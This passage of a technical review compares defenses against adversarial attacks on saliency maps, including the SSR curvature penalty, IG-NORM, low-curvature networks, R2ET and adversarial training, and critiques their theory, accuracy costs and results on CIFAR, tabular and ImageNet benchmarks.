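where Hₖ is the Hessian of logit k. SSR penalizes only the first term. In a ReLU network the second term is zero inside every region and sits entirely at the kinks, where the logit gradients jump. Singla and colleagues set the kinks aside because a randomly chosen image almost never lies exactly on one. That is a sound reason when the aim is to explain a single image, but an attack moves the image across many kinks.

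The two-neuron network illustrates this omission. Let its output be the difference between two logits. At an output of 0.01, p is almost exactly 0.5, and the penalized eigenvalue is 0.25 in the lower and upper regions and 0.5 in the wedge between them. None of these values reflects the gradient's right-angle turn within a distance of about 0.014. Dividing the output by ten makes the eigenvalues 100 times smaller, but the gradient still turns by a right angle over the same path.

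Making the network more confident can also lower the penalty. With u = (2, 2) and a logit difference of 4, the eigenvalue is 0.14. Doubling both logits for every image quadruples ‖u‖², but p moves so close to 1 that the eigenvalue drops to 0.01. The doubling doesn't change the direction of u at any image, so an attacker could change the map's direction as much as before.

Whether the penalty affects a saliency map depends on which score the map explains. Wang and colleagues allow either the logit or the probability of the predicted class. When the prediction is correct, the gradient of the probability is −p_y times the gradient of the loss, so the two gradients have the same pattern with opposite signs. The penalty therefore applies directly to the probability map, but only inside a linear region of the network.

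A logit map is constant inside a linear region, so the penalized Hessian does not measure how the map changes. Adding the same function to every logit also leaves the penalty unchanged, because the probabilities and the loss stay the same. But it adds the function's gradient to every logit map, and that gradient can be arbitrarily unstable.

A reviewer asked Wang and colleagues why they had not used the approximation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which compares the gradients at two nearby images. Wang and colleagues chose the closed formula because it was the first to give a Hessian for ReLU networks. But comparing gradients also works with ReLU and includes the jumps at any kinks between the two images, so it looks like the better choice for this purpose.

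SSR may still help by making the logit gradients smaller and more alike. With two classes, the eigenvalue equals the squared length of the loss gradient times p/(1 − p), so SSR acts much like a penalty on that gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that penalizing the loss gradient approximates adversarial training. They add that two gradients can differ by at most twice the length of the longest gradient nearby, so shorter gradients also limit how much the map can change.

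However, that limit is on the absolute size of the change in the map. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, show three altered maps that are equally far from an original, measured by the sum of absolute differences, but have very different rank correlations with it. They conclude that a defense should control the angle between maps. In their view, adversarial training helps by smoothing the decision surface but does not target the angle. The same holds for SSR.

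### Attacks on CIFAR-10

The theory gives little reason to expect much from SSR, so the experiment matters more. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks with SSR, adversarial training or IG-NORM, and attacked the saliency maps of 500 CIFAR-10 images. They used the same attacks as on their naturally trained networks, with limits of 2 to 16 gray levels on the change to each pixel value.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, introduced IG-NORM. Its training loss is

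L₀ + μ · max ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty, IG(x, x̃) is the Integrated Gradients map of the loss along the line from the training image x to an altered image x̃, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute scores. At every step, an inner attack first searches for the x̃ that makes this sum large, and training then updates the weights to reduce it. The update requires second derivatives, which makes the method slow.

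The table gives the results for the plain gradient under the top-k attack. As before, dividing each area by three gives the average cosine distance.

| Training | Cosine-distance area | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.70 | – | – |
| SSR | 0.45 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR lowered the average distance by about a third, from 0.23 to 0.15. Wang and colleagues report that it beat natural training on nearly every measure and for all the explanation methods they attacked. SSR therefore protected the maps, but these results don't show that it did so by lowering the curvature in the theorem.

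The accuracies are on the training images and don't show how well the networks classify new ones. Wang and colleagues also give no figure for the naturally trained network, so their claim that SSR works without a significant loss of accuracy has no baseline. For a rough comparison, the small network that Dombrowski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 88.6% on test images, and accuracy is usually lower on new images than on training images. A ResNet-20 that correctly classifies only 81.2% of its training images has probably lost a good deal of accuracy, although short training could explain part of the gap.

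Stronger penalties lowered training accuracy, which after 25 epochs was 81% at κ = 0.3, 78% at 0.5, 70% at 0.7 and 62% at 0.9. The larger values didn't reliably make the maps more robust, and could give worse top-k overlap than κ = 0.3, the value Wang and colleagues chose for the main experiment.

Reusing these settings requires checking the pixel scale. Wang and colleagues recommend s = 1,000,000 for pixels from 0 to 255 and s = 1 for pixels from 0 to 1. Rescaling pixels from the first range to the second multiplies the Hessian by 255², or about 65,000, so the first setting is about 15 times as strong as the second.

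### Adversarial training as a rival

SSR's lead over adversarial training, 0.45 to 0.55, is weak evidence of which method is better. Wang and colleagues tried four strengths of SSR and compared them using the top-k attack on 500 images, but the main comparison includes only one setting of adversarial training. A reviewer objected to this and asked for curves of robustness against test accuracy for every method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training's settings affect the result.

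The chosen setting also looks mild. The network was trained on perturbations of length at most 0.25. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by 2 gray levels gives a length of 0.43, so even the smallest attribution attacks could be larger than any perturbation used in training. At 16 gray levels the length is 3.5.

Stronger adversarial training can make saliency maps much more stable. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against changes of up to 8 gray levels. Under the top-k attack, its plain gradient had a cosine-distance area of 0.31, compared with 0.93 for the naturally trained ResNet-50. Its attacked maps kept 74% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, compared with 24% for the naturally trained network. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that adversarial training stabilizes maps effectively, particularly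 on CIFAR-10, though it can reduce accuracy and lengthen training.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, SSR took a quarter less time per epoch than adversarial training, but it would take much longer than adversarial training on a dataset with many classes.

### The price of IG-NORM's stability

IG-NORM has by far the most stable maps in the table, with an average cosine distance of 0.04. But its network misclassified half of its training images, and few people would want explanations of such a poor classifier, however stable they are. Wang and colleagues meant to keep training accuracies equal, but they say IG-NORM converged slowly and depended heavily on the initial weights, so they reported the best of several attempts.

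The low accuracy may have caused some of the stability. A network that ignores the image has an IG-NORM penalty of zero, and a network that has learned only a simple function may have few kinks for an attacker to exploit. In Wang and Kong's 2024 tests, IG-NORM had almost no advantage over TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Those tests used a different attack and measure, but they suggest that much of the gap between 0.12 and 0.55 comes from how these particular networks were trained.

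## Building low curvature into the layers of a network

SSR and the CIFAR-10 Hessian penalty both require curvature calculations at every training image, which slows training. They also penalize absolute curvature, which a network can reduce just by shrinking its gradient. Srinivas and colleagues designed low-curvature neural networks (LCNNs) to avoid both problems. They penalize a few numbers in the network's layers during training and evaluate the trained network by its relative curvature.

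### Curvature relative to the gradient

They define relative curvature, which they call normalized curvature, as

C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε).

Here ‖H‖ is the spectral norm of the Hessian, which is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and ε is a small constant that keeps the ratio finite where the gradient vanishes. This suits saliency maps because people read them for their pattern and not their scale. Multiplying a model's output by ten shows the difference at x = (0, 0):

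- g(x) = x₁² + 2x₂ has gradient length 2, Hessian norm 2 and relative curvature 1.
- 10·g(x) has gradient length 20, Hessian norm 20 and relative curvature 1.

Moving the input to (0.1, 0) changes the gradient of g from (0, 2) to (0.2, 2) and the gradient of 10·g from (0, 20) to (2, 20). The second change is ten times as large, but both gradients turn by 5.7 degrees.

In the experiments, f is the training loss rather than a class score. Srinivas and colleagues chose it because a network's logit gradients can be unrelated to its predictions. However, relative curvature then depends partly on the scale of the logits. With two classes, let p be the probability of the correct class, u the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and K the Hessian of that difference. Then

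∇f = −(1 − p) u and H = (1 − p)(p·uuᵀ − K),

so the relative curvature is at most p‖u‖ + ‖K‖/‖u‖. The second part limits how fast the map's pattern can change. The first comes from softmax and, as in the two-class example for SSR, only makes the map fade or brighten. A fall in the relative curvature of the loss therefore doesn't always mean a more stable pattern.

The factor 1 − p cancels in the ratio, which probably accounts for a result that Srinivas and colleagues did not explain. Gradients and Hessians were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, but relative curvature differed by only 2% to 15%. Networks are usually more confident on their training images, which makes 1 − p smaller there and shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian.

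### A bound on the relative change

Suppose the relative curvature is at most C everywhere within a distance r of the image x. Along a path of length r, the gradient's length can then grow by a factor of at most exp(rC), because it grows at a rate of at most C times itself. The Hessian on the path is at most C times the gradient's length there. For any perturbation δ of length r, it follows that

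‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ rC · exp(rC).

When rC is small, the right side is close to rC. If the right side equals 0.5, the gradient can turn by at most 30 degrees. If it exceeds 1, the bound allows any pattern.

The bound reaches 1 when rC is 0.57. The LCNN with the lowest curvature on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average relative curvature of 25. Even if no image exceeded that average, the guarantee would only cover perturbations shorter than 0.022. With pixels between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each value by about a tenth of a gray level. An attack that changes every value by 2 gray levels is almost 20 times as long, so the evidence for LCNNs has to come from experiments.

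### From single layers to the whole network

For a chain of one-dimensional layers f₁, …, f_L, the chain rule gives

|f″/f′| ≤ Σᵢ |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| · |f₁′| ⋯ |fᵢ₋₁′|.

Each layer contributes its own relative curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. A steep early layer matters because it moves the inputs of later layers through their bends faster. (The printed version also multiplies by the slope of layer i itself, which makes the limit too low.)

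Srinivas and colleagues extend this bound to wide layers by replacing each slope with the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small change, and multiplying each term by the layer's width. The extended bound doesn't hold in general. For f(x) = softplus(x) + softplus(−x) with β = 1, the slope at x = 0.1 is 0.05 and the second derivative is 0.50, so the relative curvature is 10, while the formula gives a limit of 2.8. The bound fails here because the two neurons' contributions nearly cancel in the gradient but add up in the Hessian.

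Controlling the layers does limit absolute curvature. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had already derived a global limit on the Hessian's eigenvalues from the weights and the activation's derivatives. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a rule that also covers residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Let L be the most a function can stretch a change in its input, and M the fastest its derivative can change. When f follows g, the combined function has

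M ≤ M_g · L_f + M_f · L_g².

Applying the rule layer by layer gives a limit for the whole network. If no layer stretches distances, the limit is the sum of the layers' values of M.

### What changes in each layer

An LCNN keeps the layout of an ordinary convolutional network but replaces its activations with centered softplus:

s₀(x) = (1/β) ln((1 + exp(βx)) / 2).

The relative curvature of softplus is β times one minus its slope, so it never exceeds β. Training adjusts a separate β for each layer, and a penalty pushes it down. Centering subtracts (ln 2)/β from softplus to make small values of β usable in deep networks. This doesn't change the activation's derivatives, but it makes the output zero at x = 0 and lets the function approach x/2 as β approaches zero. A chain of centered neurons keeps an input of 0 at 0, without the upward drift of ordinary softplus.

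As in the CIFAR-10 experiments, larger weights can cancel the effect of a small β. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the weights of every convolutional and fully connected layer by the layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, so that this factor becomes exactly 1.

Batch normalization could undo the constraint. It subtracts each channel's average and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which multiplies variations by 100 in a channel with a standard deviation of 0.01. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks with batch normalization whose sensitivity to the input grows exponentially with depth. These networks are worst cases built for a proof, and trained networks may be much less sensitive.

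When Srinivas and colleagues limited the stretching factor of batch normalization to 1, training tended to diverge or fail to start. They instead gave each batch normalization layer a learned limit, γ. If a layer would stretch its input by more than γ, they scaled down its whole output so that the factor equaled γ.

The penalty for the two learned quantities is

0.0001 · Σ βᵢ + 0.00001 · Σ ln γⱼ.

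Calculating the penalty requires no images or second derivatives, so it takes almost no computation. Srinivas and colleagues add the logarithms of the γ values because multiplying the values, as the layer bound does, would make the penalty grow exponentially with depth.

They also tested LCNNs with a separate penalty on the length of the loss gradient. In the two-class formula, this penalty reduces p‖u‖ while the low-curvature layers reduce K, so the two should work well together, although the gradient penalty directly affects only the map's brightness, not its pattern.

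### Curvature and accuracy on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and averaged the results of two runs. Their standard network used β = 1,000, which makes it behave almost like a ReLU network. They also compared LCNNs against softplus combined with weight decay, adversarial training, and CURE, the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Relative curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
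|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 16.2% | 100 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 17.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% | 270 |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% | 500 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% | 500 |

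The LCNN had about a quarter of the standard network's relative curvature and a slightly larger gradient, so the reduction did not come from shrinking the gradient. But softplus with weight decay reached the same relative curvature in less time. The special layers helped only in combination with the gradient penalty, which brought relative curvature down to 25. No experiment combined plain softplus and weight decay with that penalty, so a simpler network might have done as well.

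Accuracy barely changed, partly because Srinivas and colleagues chose the strongest penalties that did not reduce it. The main drawback is longer training. At the reported speeds, 200 epochs on one graphics card take about 6 hours for the standard network, 9 for the LCNN and 19 for the LCNN with the gradient penalty. Adversarial training takes about 28.

The gains were smaller in other settings. With ResNet-18, the combined method reduced relative curvature about elevenfold on CIFAR-100 but only fivefold on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With VGG-11, a simpler convolutional network, it reduced curvature a little over threefold on both datasets. Accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points of the standard network's in each case.

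### Gradient stability under random noise

Srinivas and colleagues tested gradient stability on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using random noise, not attacks on the saliency maps. They added noise with a length between 0.001 and 0.1 and measured how far the gradient moved relative to its original length. This relative change was about a tenth as large for the LCNN with the gradient penalty as for the standard network, in line with the LCNN's lower relative curvature.

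This noise is very faint. If pixels run from 0 to 1, noise of length 0.1 changes a typical value by less than half a gray level, about a fourteenth of the strongest Gaussian noise that Dombrowski and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The measure also includes changes in the gradient's length, which don't affect PCC, so some of the tenfold improvement could come from maps whose overall brightness changes less.

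### Robustness of the predictions

The attacks in the experiments targeted the predictions rather than the saliency maps. The table gives accuracy under perturbations of length 0.2. Under attack, the LCNN alone did hardly better than the standard network, while the gradient penalty alone more than doubled the standard network's accuracy. A network with low relative curvature can still have a steep loss, so even a small perturbation can change the predicted class, though the saliency map could be stable.

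The networks ranked in the same order under a stronger attack, with accuracies of 22% for the standard network, 24% for the LCNN, 50% with the gradient penalty, 52% with both and 55% with adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues describe low curvature as necessary for this kind of robustness, but their proof gives only an upper limit on how much the loss can change. It shows that low curvature and a small gradient are sufficient together, not that either is necessary.

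### Which component does the work

Srinivas and colleagues also trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with one change at a time:

| Change | Relative curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 271 | 77.4% |
| Spectral normalization of convolutions | 359 | 77.6% |
| Constrained batch normalization | 66 | 77.3% |
| Centered softplus | 57 | 77.3% |
| All three | 69 | 77.3% |

Centered softplus gave the lowest relative curvature, and constrained batch normalization was nearly as good. Either one alone matched the complete design. Spectral normalization accounts for most of the LCNN's extra training time but did not help. It divides a convolution's weights by a constant, which divides the output and the output's standard deviation by the same amount. Ordinary batch normalization then divides the output by that standard deviation, so the constant cancels.

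In the notes to their published code, Srinivas and colleagues suggest a simpler recipe that combines centered softplus, a large penalty on β and the gradient penalty. They warn that their theory does not support it and that it may fail on unusual architectures.

### Later work on smoother layers

Later studies suggest that building smoothness into a network can reduce accuracy more than it did in these experiments. Entesari and colleagues used their provable limit on absolute curvature as a training penalty on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 61.2% for a network with six convolutional layers but stayed at about 62% for a fully connected network. They were seeking guarantees for predictions and did not examine saliency maps.

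In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation function in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Predictions were most robust when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, which for softplus means a β between 16 and 40. Networks with smoother activations were less able to fit the data. A designer who wants both stable saliency maps and robust predictions may have to compromise on β, though Yu and colleagues did not measure maps and trained only one network per setting.

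Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, added smoothing after the first block of layers. They blurred each channel with a Gaussian filter, mixed the blurred channels with learned weights and added the result to the original channels. They combined this with adversarial training and tested the maps with Gaussian noise. The maps were more stable than with adversarial training alone, most clearly on Imagenette, but adding the blur lowered test accuracy on that dataset from 70.8% to 66.6%. Ordinary training reached 96.3%. They did not train a network with the blur alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

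Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the layers as they are and train with a larger learning rate, which tends to produce solutions with lower input curvature. On Imagenette, this method reached competitive accuracy with little extra computation, while an explicit curvature penalty took about four times as long. The method could also suit networks with self-attention layers, which the LCNN design does not cover.

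### A new model instead of an explanation of the old one

An LCNN's saliency map is fully faithful to the LCNN, but it doesn't explain the model already in use that the LCNN replaces. Two classifiers that are each 77% accurate can disagree on up to 46% of images if they make their mistakes on different ones, and even where they agree, they may rely on different pixels. If a hospital has been using a ReLU classifier, an LCNN trained on the same scans can't show why that classifier flagged a particular patient.

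Replacing the activations of the deployed network, and using the altered network for predictions as well as saliency maps, would avoid retraining. Hu and Balestriero replaced the activations of an ImageNet ResNet-152 with their average of softplus and Swish, without retraining. On 1,000 images, the network's accuracy under an attack on its predictions rose from 0.3% to 13.5%. They did not test saliency maps, and because the altered network is a new model, a hospital would still have to check its predictions before using it.

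## Later tests under ranking attacks and on modern networks

The papers that proposed these defenses mostly used different networks and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests most of the defenses side by side. An earlier version, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, describes the setup in more detail.

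They attacked the feature ranking because people often see only the top few features, such as a bank's main reasons for refusing a loan. An attacker can change that list without changing the map much. In one of their image examples, an altered map kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while another that was farther from the original kept 92%.

### Seven defenses under one attack

Feature i has score hᵢ(x) in the saliency map of an input x. The ranking attack uses a perturbation δ to lower the sum of the gaps hᵢ(x + δ) − hⱼ(x + δ) over all pairs in which feature i starts in the top k and feature j does not.

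The tests used three tables of personal data (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), two image sets, and two sets of brain networks (ADHD and BP). The models were:

- for the tables, a network with one hidden layer of 32 leaky ReLU neurons, which keep a small slope when they are off;
- for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18;
- for MNIST, a small convolutional network that judges whether two digits match;
- for the brain networks, a two-layer graph network that does the same for two brains.

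The attacker could move an input by a distance of up to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on the other datasets, in up to 1,000 steps for tabular data and 100 for the rest. The tabular features are binary, so a distance of 1 is equivalent to flipping one feature. For images, the effect of the limit depends on the pixel scale. Chen and colleagues used SmoothGrad noise with a standard deviation of 25.5, which suggests pixels from 0 to 255. On that scale, an attacker who spread the change evenly across a CIFAR-10 image could shift each value by less than a tenth of a gray level. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, the same limit would allow a shift of 23 gray levels.

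They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For each defense, they chose the setting with the highest top-k overlap among those whose validation AUC met a minimum close to the undefended network's AUC. The table gives the chosen setting's overlap, in percent, after the ranking attack on test data. k is 8 for the tabular datasets and 50 for MNIST and the brain networks. For CIFAR-10, the published version gives 50 and the earlier appendix gives 100.

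| Defense | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 69.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Exact Hessian penalty | 89.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 | – | – | – | – |
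| SSR | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| R2ET (their own method) | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| *AUC without defense* | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| *Minimum AUC* | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

None of the curvature defenses beat the undefended network on every dataset. Softplus raised the overlap by 10 to 15 points on the tabular datasets, but by only 4 on MNIST and less than 1 on CIFAR-10, and it lowered the overlap slightly on the brain-network datasets. The estimated Hessian penalty raised the overlap by 26 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10, 13 on ADHD and 6 on BP, but lowered it by up to 5 on the tabular datasets. Weight decay never changed the overlap by much more than 4 points. The exact Hessian penalty and SSR, which required too much computation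 for the larger inputs, raised the overlap slightly on Adult and lowered it on Bank and COMPAS.

The results depended as much on the attack as on the defense. When the attacker maximized the squared distance between the maps, the undefended ADHD network kept 81% of its top features, compared with 46% under the ranking attack. Testing with the distance attack alone would have made this network seem fairly safe.

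### Why the exact penalties failed on the tables

Chen and colleagues take the weak results of the Hessian penalties as evidence that low curvature is not enough. For the tabular datasets, the architecture offers a simpler explanation. These networks turn a single score into a probability with a sigmoid, so the gradient keeps the same pattern throughout a linear region, as in the two-class example for SSR. Features can therefore swap ranks only at the kinks between regions, where the Hessian is undefined. The exact Hessian penalty and SSR penalized only the curvature of the sigmoid, while softplus smoothed the kinks.

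The estimated penalty also differs from the one Dombrowski and colleagues used. It compares the gradient at x with the gradient a tiny step away in the direction given by the gradient's signs, instead of using a random vector. This limits the curvature along that one direction rather than the Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian.

The defended CIFAR-10 networks differ less than their names suggest, because they all started from the trained undefended network, had ReLU replaced with softplus, and trained for at most ten more epochs.

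Smoothing the saliency map instead of the network gave mixed results. Applying SmoothGrad to the undefended networks raised the overlap from 59% to 68% on MNIST and by 6 to 9 points on the tabular datasets, but lowered it from 46% to 39% on ADHD and from 69% to 60% on BP.

### Adversarial training in a fairer test

Adversarial training did badly in this comparison, but Chen and colleagues used a fast version that finds each training attack in a single step, and they acknowledge that its results are unstable. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) tested stronger versions on Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of a late layer, weighted by their gradients. Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, protected the maps better than defenses designed to protect them. One of these defenses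 trains the network to give similar maps for an image and randomly perturbed copies of it, much as a Hessian penalty does.

The protection also carried over to types of attack not used in training. But every technique they tested lowered accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points, far more than Chen and colleagues' AUC limits were meant to allow. Grad-CAM depends on gradients only in the later layers, so the ranking of defenses could differ for input gradients.

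### The gap between two scores

The main theoretical objection to curvature as the sole target holds for any network. Features i and j swap places only when the gap hᵢ − hⱼ reaches zero. Row i of the input Hessian, Hᵢ, gives the rate at which hᵢ changes with the input, so the gap can shrink by at most ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ per unit of distance. The order is therefore safe as long as

‖δ‖ < (hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)) / max ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖,

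where the maximum runs over all inputs within the attacker's reach. A defense that halves the Hessian but also halves the gap gains nothing.

For example, take two smooth networks with two input features, which near (0, 0) compute

A(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁² and B(x) = 1.1x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₁².

Suppose the attacker moves the input to (−0.2, 0.2), a distance of 0.28. This leaves B's output at exactly zero.

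| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian norm | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient at (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1.1, 1) |
| Gap between the scores | 2 | 0.1 |
| Distance within which the order is safe | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient at (−0.2, 0.2) | (2.2, 1) | (0.9, 1) |

Network A has four times the Hessian norm of network B, but the attack changes the top-ranked feature only in B, where the second feature overtakes the first. Relative curvature would also have led us to expect B to be more robust, since it is 0.67 for B and 1.26 for A. The gradients turn by almost the same angle, 6.0 degrees for A and 5.7 for B, so cosine distance would barely distinguish the two attacks.

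How much this matters depends on how much of the explanation people see. B's two features had nearly equal scores before the attack and still do afterwards, so a heatmap would look much the same. But if a bank gives an applicant only the most important reason, the attack changes the whole explanation.

Scores from real networks support this. On the Bank dataset, the undefended network kept 98% of its top two features but only 83% of its top eight. One feature scored far above the rest, while the lower scores were close together and easy to reorder.

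### How much the gap adds in practice

R2ET trains a network to keep large gaps in saliency between the top k features and the rest, and also penalizes the Hessian. The gap term made the biggest difference on tabular data. Without any Hessian penalty, it kept 97.5% of the top features on Adult, 100% on Bank and 91.0% on COMPAS, well above the results for the estimated Hessian penalty on all three. On images, the gap term added little to that penalty. Combining the two raised the score from 85.2% to 85.7% on MNIST but lowered it from 77.1% to 75.0% on CIFAR-10.

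Chen and colleagues compared their own method, R2ET, with its rivals, and some of their choices favor it. They tested four variants of R2ET and two forms of the gap reward, and reported the better form. Among the image and brain datasets, R2ET's largest lead over the Hessian penalty was on ADHD, 71.6% to 58.2%, but its test AUC there was 0.717, compared with 0.762 for the Hessian penalty and 0.766 for the undefended network. On BP, they put the Hessian penalty's winning score in parentheses because of its low AUC, although that AUC was only 0.024 below the undefended network's.

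They also counted how many steps an attacker needed to swap the first pair of features on COMPAS. Across inputs, this number correlated at 0.89 with "thickness", their measure of how well the feature order holds on the way to nearby inputs, but at only 0.06 with the Hessian norm. Part of the correlation with thickness is built in, because they measured thickness on the way to attacked inputs, where an early swap directly lowers it. The weak correlation with the Hessian norm is unsurprising in a network whose Hessian omits the kinks. Thickness measured with random noise still predicted the number of steps much better than the Hessian norm did, so thickness does seem to carry information that curvature lacks.

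The safe distance combines both quantities as the inverse of a relative curvature, with the gap in place of the gradient's length. Chen and colleagues found it hard to train networks from scratch with this ratio. When they used it to fine-tune trained networks, the overlap reached 93% on Adult, 100% on Bank and 87% on COMPAS, at least as high as with any Hessian penalty in the same test.

### Networks with smooth activations

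Many current networks use GELU, which is xΦ(x), or SiLU, which is Swish with η = 1, so they have no ReLU kinks to remove. The second derivative peaks at about 0.80 for GELU, 0.5 for SiLU and β/4 for softplus. By this measure, GELU is as smooth as softplus with β = 3.2, and SiLU is as smooth as softplus with β = 2. Both values are close to the β of around 1 that Dombrowski and colleagues recommend for β-smoothing. If a smooth activation were enough to make saliency maps stable, these networks would have stable maps without any defense.

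*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) attacked the saliency maps of six ImageNet networks. The attack could change each input value by at most 0.1, which is about 25 gray levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. It ran for 100 steps from each of three starting points and had to preserve the predicted class. For ReLU networks, the attack computed the perturbation on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, as Dombrowski and colleagues had done.

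Their score divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image, so a lower score means a more stable map. The table gives scores for Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, and IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients. The noise columns use the worst of 50 random perturbations.

| Network | Activation | Integrated Gradients, noise | SmoothGrad, noise | Integrated Gradients, attack | IDGI, attack |
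|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30 | 102 | 117 | 65 |
| MobileNetV4 | Partly ReLU | 23 | 24 | 41 | 40 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 19 | 17 | 65 | 78 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 134 | 17 | 66 | 66 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 21 | 12 | 52 | 58 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42 | 40 | 78 | 62 |

A smooth activation was not enough to make the maps stable. Even at ViT-Base's score of 52, changing the image by 2% of its length changes the Integrated Gradients map by about the map's length. ResNet101 had the least stable Integrated Gradients maps under attack, which fits the theory. But MobileNetV4 had the most stable maps, even though it still uses ReLU in part. With IDGI, ResNet101's stability was in the middle of the range for the smooth networks.

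These networks also differ in size, layout and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the activation. Srinivas and colleagues provide better evidence. They replaced only the activation of a ResNet-18, which reduced its relative curvature to about a fifth of its original value. Networks with smooth activations can still have unstable saliency maps because the activation is only one factor in the Hessian. Large weights can restore the curvature that a smooth activation removes, and attention layers multiply functions of the input together, which adds curvature whatever the activation.

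The noise and attack columns are only roughly comparable. EVA-02's noise score is twice its attack score, though an effective attack should do at least as much damage as noise. A few extreme images may have inflated the noise score, whereas the attack scores are medians over images and so are less sensitive to outliers.

### Stable maps that say little

Myana and colleagues' method scored between 1 and 14 under the same attack, far better than Integrated Gradients or IDGI. It divides each change in the output along the path among the pixels, using weights from a softmax of the squared gradients divided by a temperature of 3. When the squared gradients are much smaller than 3, every pixel gets almost the same weight, and an almost constant map changes little in relative terms whatever the network does. Myana and colleagues note that if the temperature is too high, the map no longer separates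 informative pixels from uninformative ones. The low scores therefore don't show that the pattern visible after rescaling the map is equally stable.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarks explanation methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. Attention Rollout, which traces the attention weights through the layers, was very stable under random noise on the transformer ViT-B/16, with a maximum change of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, changed by 17.18 on ViT-B/16 and by only 0.19 on a convolutional network. On Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

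The benchmark also reports a spike in instability on Swin for VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input. It suggests that noise pushes patches across window edges, but this seems doubtful because noise changes pixel values, not patch positions.

Robust predictions do not guarantee robust saliency maps. *eXIAA* (2025) attacked gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based method on ImageNet. It found that one architecture's greater resistance to input noise did not seem to extend to its explanations.

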